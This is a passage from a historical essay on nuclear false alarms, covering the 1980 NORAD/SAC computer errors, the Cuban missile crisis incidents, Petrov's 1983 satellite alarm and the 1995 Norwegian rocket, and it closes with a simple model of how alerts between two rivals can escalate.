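| 02:40 | Pentagon, at about this time: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed | The information was false | The conference continued |
| 02:49–02:51 | Unclear | – | Pentagon moved to a threat assessment conference; Pacific Command's aircraft took off |
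| 02:54 | Unclear | Formal "no" | – |
| 02:57–02:58 | – | – | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

The false numbers never appeared at NORAD, because its screens received their data by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. When SAC called about 200 missiles, NORAD's officers could say that their sensors had detected nothing, but they could not see the false message SAC had received.

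The accounts disagree about some of these steps. Hart and Goldwater's is the only official account that mentions SAC's call to NORAD before the engines started. Borning mentions it too, but he relied mainly on their report. If the call took place, SAC ordered its crews to the bombers just after hearing that there was no attack. Borning says the alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds. Brown's 7 June memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) gives 32 minutes from the first false display to the end of the conference. Borning also says that land-based missile crews went to a higher alert and that commanders notified submarines, but Brown mentions neither.

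### Steps that followed from the procedure

SAC's duty officer started the bombers because his instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. Brown (1980) explained the reasoning to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on a warning to get them away before missiles arrived. SAC therefore had to raise its alert on every indication, however unlikely the attack might later seem.

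SAC did not make its crews wait for NORAD to rule on each alarm, because waiting might lose the bombers in a real attack, while a false alarm used some fuel and disrupted a night's sleep. This meant the duty officer could act on a warning without believing it. According to Borning, about 100 B-52 crews started their engines while the sensors were detecting nothing.

The emergency command aircraft also began its preparations automatically. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, it had taxied into position by the time the submarine missiles disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles. The senior watch officer there then told the crew to stay in place.

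Pacific Command's airborne command post in Hawaii took off after NORAD had called the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The aircraft would have passed orders to forces in the Pacific if headquarters on the ground had been destroyed. By 02:49 the Pentagon duty officer had been told for nine minutes that the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater say he called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since the officer could have ended the incident without moving to a higher-level conference. Whatever the officer intended, the conference was a signal for Pacific Command to protect its command post.

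Hart and Goldwater say the aircraft took off after the NORAD commander stated that there was no threat, but according to the times in Budura's paper, it took off about three minutes before the formal "no". In both accounts, the crew was responding to the conference, whose participants already doubted the warning.

### The same error three days later

NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the fault, and installed software meant to catch any repeat. On the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred, and the new software did not catch it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Seconds later the Pentagon's screen showed six and the Maryland post's screen showed 2,020, so the command posts' screens again disagreed.

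Two minutes after the first display, SAC sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. About a minute and a half later, NORAD expressed no confidence in the warning. The conference ended four minutes after the first display, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, until shortly after the false numbers stopped.

The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference on this date as well, probably by mistake. Odom's White House note of the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers kept the alarm below that level and that the emergency command aircraft did not move.

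The fault and SAC's rule were the same as on 3 June. Officers at the Pentagon now knew that the system could produce random numbers, and they finished in four minutes instead of 32. SAC still started its engines, because its rule took no account of how reliable the indication was.

Soon afterwards, the rule changed to require SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's processed warning with the data SAC received directly from satellites and some radars before alerting the crews. According to Budura, SAC would instead wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or a sensor reported directly. Under either version, the crews would not have started their engines on either day in June. SAC might still have changed its readiness in March, when sensors had detected real missiles.

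Hart and Goldwater add that the new instruction applied "under most conditions" but do not list the exceptions. An exemption for crises would be reasonable, because that is when a delay could lead to the loss of the most bombers, but it would suspend the stricter rule just when officers were most inclined to believe a false display. The exceptions might instead have covered broken sensors or lost communications.

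NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that would sound at NORAD if a message reporting missiles went out. These changes prevented the same error with little loss of speed, which a stricter rule for the bombers could not do.

### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings reached American forces that were already on high alert. After President Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, American forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) then went to DEFCON 2. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, reconstructed the accidents of those weeks in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps follows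 his account.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and triggered the klaxon that ordered interceptors to take off. These were F-106s armed with nuclear weapons for use against bombers. Their pilots had been told to expect no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. They were starting down the runway when officers learned from Duluth that there was no attack, and somebody raced out in a car and signalled them to stop.

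The wiring fault could have sounded the klaxon on any night, but the nuclear-armed interceptors were at Volk Field only because the Air Force had sent them there during the alert to protect them from a first strike. The alert had also ruled out a drill, which would otherwise have been the most likely innocent explanation for the klaxon. Neither effect came directly from anything the Soviet Union did that night. A pilot who took off would still have needed to find a target, so the immediate danger was probably an accident with the weapons or an attack on a friendly aircraft.

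On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Tampa, Florida. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* explains that they had been running a test tape when a satellite appeared over the horizon in the direction of Cuba. NORAD discovered the mistake when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

The Air Force had turned the Moorestown radar toward Cuba for the crisis, since its main warning radars faced north. Sagan found that the neighbouring radars that operators might have used to check the report were not working at the time. The office that usually told the operators about passing satellites was doing other work because of the emergency. The alert therefore hastily added a source of warnings and removed some of the information needed to check them. A more experienced crew with a satellite timetable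 might have recognised the object despite the crisis.

High alert made some parts of the system less likely to overreact to doubtful warnings. In October 1962 SAC had bombers in the air around the clock, so it had less need to launch more of them on a single radar report. Commanders could wait to see whether a missile hit Tampa, partly because one missile could not have destroyed their ability to retaliate. In 1980, in peacetime, SAC's bombers were on the ground, and crews started their engines when warning screens showed incoming missiles. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive and dangerous, however, and led to several crashes with nuclear weapons aboard.

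Test data contributed to both the Moorestown alarm and the alarm of 9 November 1979. NORAD took the Moorestown alarm more seriously and for longer, even though it involved one missile instead of hundreds, but more aircraft took off in 1979. It is hard to attribute either difference to the alert level, because NORAD had no infrared satellites to check the radar against in 1962, and the simulated attack in 1979 was much larger.

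Sagan also found that the higher alert failed to stop a routine missile test. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts that an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test when the alert began. Crews put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base but launched the Atlas as planned. Nobody on the American side mistook the launch for an attack, but a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have.

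### How close the false alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They called the bomber alert prudent and stressed that trained people had evaluated the data at every stage. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had given three reasons to reject the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each post was seeing something different.

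The senators' conclusion holds for what happened in June. A launch would have required NORAD to express confidence, officers to convene a missile attack conference and the president to give an order, none of which happened. But the senators also found "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false. They worried that the same officers might not have recognised real missiles arriving amid the stray numbers. Brown similarly told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause anyone to ignore a real one.

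Other officials were less reassured. GAO's auditors wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", but did not explain how. Brown told Carter that the faults had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but insisted that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable step based on ambiguous data. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to investigate alone. He also hoped, for political reasons, that appointing the former defence secretary James Schlesinger to lead an inquiry would keep Schlesinger out of the public debate that summer.

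The best evidence that a false warning nearly reached the president is in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who heard the account from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

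Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to 9 November, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June. June seems more likely, because that alarm began before 2:30 a.m. and lasted long enough for three calls. Brown says officers resolved the November alarm in under six minutes. The figure of 2,200 is also closer to the false counts in June. But no document from June confirms the call, and Gates was retelling a conversation years later. If the story is roughly right, sensor data revealed the error before Carter heard of it, but after a senior adviser had made up his mind about retaliation.

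Sagan doubts that people would have handled the same faults as well under worse conditions. He argues that if political tension had been serious, or Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false displays, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse. An overlap with a test was possible but unlikely. If the 147 possible threats came at random and each took ten minutes to resolve, a 33-minute false alarm had just under a 1% chance of overlapping with one.

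The effect of tension on how officers judge a warning is harder to assess. Officers rejected the June 1980 warning even though U.S.-Soviet relations were already poor, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But they had no intelligence that an attack was coming, whereas in a direct confrontation they might. Borning agrees with Hart and Goldwater that war was not close in 1979 or 1980, and gives much of the credit to procedures that left people time to notice the fault. He expects that officers would be less ready to blame the computer in a period of great tension.

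Whether checking the satellites and radars would reassure a worried officer depends on what the officer would conclude if they detected nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that in a crisis an officer sees an attack on the processed display and thinks it equally likely to be real or false. If satellites and radars would each miss a real attack 5% of the time, independently, and both detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 400. If the officer also thinks there is an even chance that an attacker would have disabled both kinds of sensor first, the probability falls only to about 1 in 3. Bruce Blair's account of NORAD treating unexplained outages as signs of attack suggests that some officers would have reasoned this way, although in June 1980 they could see that the sensors were working.

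Blair's main concern was that including the option to launch missiles under attack in U.S. war plans had weakened an older safeguard, the practice of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already landed. Waiting had exposed the Moorestown error in 1962. By 1980, a president who waited for the first explosion would have given up the option of launching before it.

Podvig questions whether the officers exercised much judgement. They could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers and kept following their checklists. He thinks the fault did not justify a missile display conference on either day, let alone a threat assessment conference. In his view, the procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, which would also have influenced the officers' judgement.

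This criticism fits SAC and the Pacific Command aircraft well, but not the Pentagon officer who decided against the wider conference in October 1979 or the watch officer who held the emergency command aircraft on the ground. Both officers declined to take the next step in a sequence because of what they knew about the warning. Podvig and the senators are also judging different decisions. The checklists controlled the early, reversible preparations, which went ahead almost regardless of the evidence. No checklist could trigger a launch, and nobody with the authority to recommend one had to rely on the false numbers alone.

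## Soviet and Russian false warnings, 1983 and 1995

The two best-known Soviet and Russian false warnings began when sensors detected something real. In September 1983 a satellite picked up what was probably sunlight reflected from clouds, and in January 1995 a radar tracked a Norwegian research rocket. The first alarm came in one of the tensest years of the Cold War and the second in a calm period. There is reason to doubt both parts of the usual account, which holds that a single officer stopped the first alarm near the bottom of the chain of command and that the second went all the way to the president.

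There is much less evidence about the Soviet and Russian warnings than about the American alarms. Podvig (2025) says in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, calls it the largest peacetime intelligence-gathering operation in history. One motive was the American plan to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, about six minutes' flight from Moscow. KGB annual reports for 1981 and 1982 confirm that the operation existed, but much of what is known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer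 who spied for Britain. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked on RYAN partly corroborated his account.

The Soviets also used a computer. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, they believed the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead, and they set up an automated system to judge "objectively" whether it was approaching that point. The system also measured NATO's military readiness. But people had to decide what the system counted and how much weight each measure got. A model of this kind would show the danger rising whenever the United States deployed a new weapon, whether or not anybody in Washington was planning an attack.

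An intelligence service that looks only for signs of hostility can easily confirm its own fears. Suppose headquarters gives its officers a list of 100 warning signs, such as lights burning late in a defence ministry, and each sign is present in 10% of ordinary weeks. About ten will turn up in a quiet week. If headquarters becomes worried and lengthens the list to 300 equally common signs, about 30 will turn up. Anyone who sees the reports without knowing the ordinary rate will think the danger has tripled. The signs are also not independent, because one military exercise can cause late nights at the ministry, aircraft movements and cancelled leave.

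Headquarters can make this worse by telling its officers what to expect. Gordievsky reported that during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November, Moscow wrongly told its stations that American forces were mobilising in Europe. An officer who looked for signs of mobilisation would probably find some, and Moscow would then treat reports prompted by its own mistake as new intelligence, another form of double counting.

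It is less clear how much RYAN influenced Soviet leaders. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that they had been genuinely afraid, but the reviewers had no access to original Soviet documents and interviewed no Soviet officials. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet General Staff, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2016) that he had felt no immediate threat of war in 1983 but had thought the United States might eventually start one. Some CIA analysts believed the Soviets were exaggerating their fears for political effect, and Jones thinks there was both real fear and propaganda.

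None of these accounts connects RYAN to how much evidence a radar or satellite crew needed before raising an alarm. Bruce Blair described a direct connection at NORAD, where he said strategic intelligence could take the place of a sensor.

### The shootdown of KAL 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet Su-15 fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had drifted far off course. Soviet fighters failed to catch it over the Kamchatka peninsula, but the Su-15 reached it over the island of Sakhalin. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet controllers assumed the airliner was a similar military aircraft.

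Transcripts that Russia later gave to investigators record commanders discussing this assumption. One general wanted to check whether the aircraft was civilian. The commander of the Sakhalin air base dismissed the idea because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka and had not identified itself, although a lost airliner would have done the same. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, fired his cannon as a warning, but he had no tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably saw nothing. He said years later that he had seen the windows and recognised a civilian type, but had not told his controllers because they did not ask. People made all of these decisions. In 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization concluded that Soviet forces had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft.

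American forces had given Soviet commanders some reason to expect intruders. According to a CIA history summarised by Jones, the U.S. military had been probing Soviet airspace since the start of the Reagan administration, and in 1981 the Navy had taken 83 ships through Soviet waters while largely evading detection. After Navy aircraft flew 20 miles inside Soviet airspace, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, ordered that any aircraft found there be shot down, and air-defence commanders who refused would be dismissed.

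That order can help explain the shootdown of KAL 007 only if it came first. In Jones's summary, both the flight and the order come after the shootdown. But Navy aircraft also flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils in April 1983, and if that is the flight in question, the order may have come before it. In that case, the commanders on Sakhalin had permission to fire and could lose their jobs for hesitating, which would help explain why they made so little effort to identify the aircraft. If the order came afterwards, Moscow responded to a disastrous misclassification by making another one more likely.

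### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the shootdown, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had entered full service only the year before. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that nine were in orbit. Podvig now says seven were working, which matches the launch and failure dates he listed in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

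American warning satellites looked down at the Earth and had to pick out a rocket's flame against clouds and snow. The first Soviet satellites could not do this, so they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, along the edge of the Earth, from long elliptical orbits that carried them nearly 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere. Once a missile had climbed five or ten miles, its flame would stand out against black space. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

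The shallow angle was also supposed to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflected from a cloud had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared light that the sensor was designed to detect.

The satellite watching the United States that night was Cosmos 1382. Forden and colleagues worked out that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed straight at the sun when the alarm sounded. They think there were clouds over Malmstrom so high that little air lay between them and the satellite. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox these could have reflected it like mirrors. The researchers call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet inquiry's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

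The computer first reported one launch and then four more, probably because other clouds reflected sunlight. It raised the alarm from a single launch to a "missile attack", and Petrov, the officer in charge, later recalled that it gave the warning its highest reliability rating. All five reports came from the same satellite and software under the same sunlight, so the last four added much less evidence than reports from four separate sensors would have. The reliability rating was based on that satellite's data alone, so it could not reveal an error that affected all of the data.

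### Petrov's judgement

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to assess the alarm and report to the command post above his. He had no launch authority. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but operators saw no missiles in the satellite picture. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

He later explained that a sudden American attack had seemed unlikely to him, even in that tense autumn. He had learned to expect a massive strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellites were unreliable. Only seven of the first 13 had lasted more than 100 days. Until 1983, each satellite also carried a self-destruct package that was triggered if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had been destroyed this way. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars detected nothing. That could have supported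 his judgement only some minutes later, because radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon.

If Petrov was right about American plans, the small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, but half of all false alarms would report so few. A report of five or fewer would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. Even if political tension had made an attack ten times as likely as usual, the small number would have more than offset that increase.

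This protection depended partly on luck. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if sunlight had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed against an attacker who began with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders and communications, much like the attack RYAN was meant to detect.

Soviet military doctrine supported Petrov's doubts about the warning. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, explains that the military expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, which would give it hours or days to raise the alert level. An attack without such a crisis therefore looked implausible. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though Soviet intelligence was searching for one at the time.

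### What the next levels could have done

In the popular version of the story, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The World, for example, says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, which would mean that it went no further.

Podvig thinks the alarm reached Petrov's superiors before his assessment did. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces and through them to the General Staff. The computer seems to have sent the first alarm through all of these levels automatically. Forden and colleagues had earlier considered this possible, because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If Podvig is right, Petrov influenced what his superiors thought of the warning but could not keep it from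 them.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes what could have followed. Duty officers at the higher command posts would have examined the satellite imagery themselves, and a report would have appeared on the most senior officers' terminals. If these senior officers had found the warning credible, they could have brought in the Soviet leader, who could then have issued a "preliminary command". This command connected the links that would carry a separate launch order. In peacetime, missile crews could not have received a launch order without it.

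The launch order itself required more evidence. In the chapter, Podvig says that the system would not normally transmit one until radars had confirmed the satellites' report, although leaders who wanted to strike first could have had the required signal generated by hand. In his 2025 paper, he says that the General Staff would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Blair took a different view of Soviet policy, but if either of Podvig's descriptions is correct, sunlight on a satellite sensor was not enough to start a war, despite what Petrov said.

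Podvig also thinks somebody higher up would have recognised the error. Two earlier cases support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, while showing his equipment to a visiting party official, ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer treated the recorded path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real one. Neither error led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

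Still, the General Staff had Petrov's assessment in September 1983, and nobody knows what it would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Issuing the preliminary command would have been serious even without a launch, because it would have removed one barrier to a later mistake.

The military appointed a commission to investigate the incident and report to the defence minister. Petrov believed its investigators wanted to blame him rather than a flawed system that had been rushed into service. The next year the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in a different orbit, high above the equator. Forden and colleagues think it was meant to give operators a second view of the missile fields from an angle where the same reflection could not appear.

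### The Norwegian rocket

At about 06:24 Greenwich time on 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from Andøya.

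Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the notice never reached the warning officers, for unknown reasons. According to a Russian newspaper article quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the notice gave the place but not the time, because the launch depended on the weather. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

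The rocket resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with one such missile, which would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before the main strike. Petrov's best argument would therefore have been less useful in 1995, since this kind of attack would at first look like a single missile.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had for the first time used his "black suitcase", a terminal that connected him to his military commanders and could be used to authorise a nuclear strike. He said that he and the commanders had tracked the rocket from beginning to end. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* gives the most alarming version, in which the alert activated the terminals of Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Strategic forces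 then received a signal to increase their readiness, and the crisis ended after about eight minutes. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the alert had reached Yeltsin's terminal but had heard that it never reached the missile crews.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's terminal was active that day. He says no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that it was, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. He thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. When Russia Matters asked him how dangerous the incident was, he gave it three out of ten.

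Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes control of the terminal as a symbol of political authority in Russia, and says that Yeltsin's staff also made a public fuss about it after his heart surgery in 1996. The officers who ran the warning system also had a reason to exaggerate, because the missile forces were trying to take it over. But officials who dismissed the incident may have wanted to protect the system's reputation. Podvig's version seems more likely to me than Yeltsin's, but most of the evidence on both sides is what people said afterwards.

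The accounts agree that the alarm ended within minutes, once the radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Forden adds that the satellites would have reassured Yeltsin. According to Podvig's list, Russia had a working satellite in all nine of its elliptical orbits that day, and they would have shown that no missiles were rising from the American missile fields. But those satellites could not detect launches from submarines at sea, so they could not have ruled out a Trident missile.

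If Yeltsin opened his terminal, he and his commanders could have issued at most the preliminary command under the standard procedure. No account suggests that they issued it. Pelopidas's *The closest we came to nuclear war* drew on a workshop, held 20 years after the launch, that brought together Norwegian, American and Russian participants for the first time.

### How far each alarm travelled

| | September 1983 | January 1995 |
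|---|---|---|
| Political climate | Very tense | Calm |
| What the sensor detected | Probably sunlight on clouds | A real rocket |
| What it looked like | Five land-based missiles | One submarine-launched missile |
| What other sensors showed | Radars detected nothing | Satellites could rule out launches from American missile fields |
| Highest level in the popular account | Petrov | President Yeltsin |
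| Highest level according to Podvig | General Staff, automatically | Probably the early-warning army |

In the popular account, the 1983 alarm stopped low in the chain of command even though the year was tense, while the 1995 alarm reached the top in a calm year. That would contradict the simple claim that tension decides how far a false alarm travels. Barrett and colleagues classified the incidents in much the same way for their model of inadvertent war, treating the 1983 alarm as equivalent to an American threat assessment conference and the 1995 alarm as equivalent to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

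Podvig's account reverses the order, with the alarm from 1983, the tense year, going higher than the one from 1995. This does little to support the simple claim that political tension makes alarms go higher. The 1983 alarm probably went up because the computer forwarded it, and there is no evidence that the political climate caused it to do so. The simulated Chinese attack of 1978 also reached the General Staff, and it began with a demonstration for a visitor.

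The choice between these accounts also affects Barrett and colleagues' estimates, because 1995 was their only calm-period case of a leader deciding not to launch. Excluding it would raise their average launch probability for each such warning from one-third to one-half, even though the reason for excluding it would be that the incident was less serious. But it should also lower the estimated number of such warnings.

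Officers' trust in their equipment seems to have mattered more than the political climate. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised a mistake. Petrov had similar doubts about his satellites. Such distrust guards against false alarms, but it also makes a missed attack more likely.

The 1983 and 1995 incidents are weak evidence for the sensible lesson Chatham House draws from them, that friendly relations help to keep uncertainty at an acceptable level. Tension may have little effect on whether an alarm reaches the General Staff but a large effect on what the General Staff does next, and there is no reliable record of senior commanders seriously considering a launch in either case.

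The two incidents also provide little evidence about rules that change with the alert level. Barrett and colleagues report that Soviet forces raised their alert around the time of the KAL 007 shootdown, but there is no evidence that the warning system had switched to its crisis procedures by 26 September. Petrov was probably working under peacetime rules, despite the tension that month.

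## How a false alarm can escalate between two sides

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning officers could reject a false attack because other sensors detected nothing. That check weakens once the other side reacts. Suppose country A's computers report missiles that do not exist, and A disperses its bombers and sends submarines to sea. Country B, unaware of the computer fault, detects the movements and raises its own alert. A's satellites then detect real activity at B's bases, which seems to confirm the first report.

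A is counting its own alarm twice. The mistake is hard to notice because the second report is accurate. B's forces are preparing, but only because A's did. Even if A's engineers find the fault an hour later, A will still face a rival on high alert.

### A minimal model

Give each side an alert score, measured in points above its normal level. When A's score rises by one point, B's rises by b points in response. When B's rises by one point, A's rises by a points. One full exchange therefore multiplies the original rise by a × b. If a false alarm first adds s points to A's alert and neither side stands down, A's total rise is

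s × (1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = s / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. With a and b both at 0.5, the total is only a third larger than the first rise. With both at 0.9, it is more than five times as large. If ab is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and both alerts climb until they reach the top level, fighting starts or somebody stops reacting.

Threat-dependent authority can raise both numbers. Here a is the share of B's preparations that A detects, multiplied by the response that A's rules call for to each point detected. In calm conditions, A might detect half of what B does and match it point for point, so a is 0.5. On high alert, A has more sensors running and detects 80%. Its commanders may also prepare without asking, and add 1.5 points for every point they see, so a is 1.2. The table applies these invented figures to a false alarm of 10 points.

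| Rules in force | a | b | a × b | Points added to A's alert by the third exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Only A on high alert | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Both on high alert | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 30 |

The loop grows only when both sides have loosened their rules. If B kept adding 0.5 points for each of A's, A could add 1.9 for each of B's and the loop would die out, so restraint on one side can be enough. But when ab is above 1, finding the original fault may not stop the escalation. A can cancel its first 10 points and the alerts will still climb, because by then A is responding to B.

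Nobody has measured a or b for any pair of countries, and both would change during a crisis as leaders talked to each other or lost their nerve. Better detection can also lower them. If A can see that B has moved its bombers but left its submarines in port, A has some reason to think B is not about to attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both prefer peace might still fight. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

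The fear is more dangerous when a side gains more by shooting first. Suppose a country would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if peace held. Striking first makes sense only if the country thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the loss to 30, the chance of attack only has to be more than 30%. Horowitz and colleagues quote Schelling's view that stability holds "only when neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back".

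A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait before acting, so it reacts less strongly to the other side's alert. But some steps that protect forces also look like preparations to use them. If A disperses its bombers, for example, it has less fear of losing them, but B may become more afraid of being bombed.

### Bracken on tightly linked alerts

Near the end of the Cold War, the political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that warning systems had joined the American and Soviet arsenals into a single system. A conventional army could lose one unit without reacting everywhere else, but a single submarine might destroy much of a nuclear power's bomber fleet or kill its leaders. Each side therefore watched for small threats and reacted to them quickly under central command, and the other side's sensors detected the reaction almost at once.

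Bracken thought this arrangement dealt well with single faults in peacetime, when many people and sensors checked each report. He worried that a higher alert removes some of those checks. "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert," he wrote. He compared the danger to 1914, when one army's mobilisation set off another's and the political leaders could not reverse the process.

His best example of misleading reports comes from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, that 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there, and that a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. The jets were actually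 swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

Alarming reports are much more likely to coincide when a network produces more of them, though four in one night seemed too many for coincidence. If such reports arrive at random and average one a night, four or more will arrive on about 2% of nights. If a crisis doubles the average, four or more will arrive on about 14% of nights.

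The 1956 reports alarmed only one side. Bracken's example of two sides reacting to each other is from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft, partly to show that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon moved back into the Atlantic. The Soviet Union responded to a higher American alert by reducing the threat, so in the model b was negative and the loop damped itself. Bracken expected a different result in a crisis, when neither side might be willing to back away, but this case does not show that.

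### Brezhnev's protest

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is an example of one step in the loop, the Soviet response to an American alert. On 14 November, three days after American newspapers reported the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a private message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. According to the National Security Archive, it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert before the newspaper reports.

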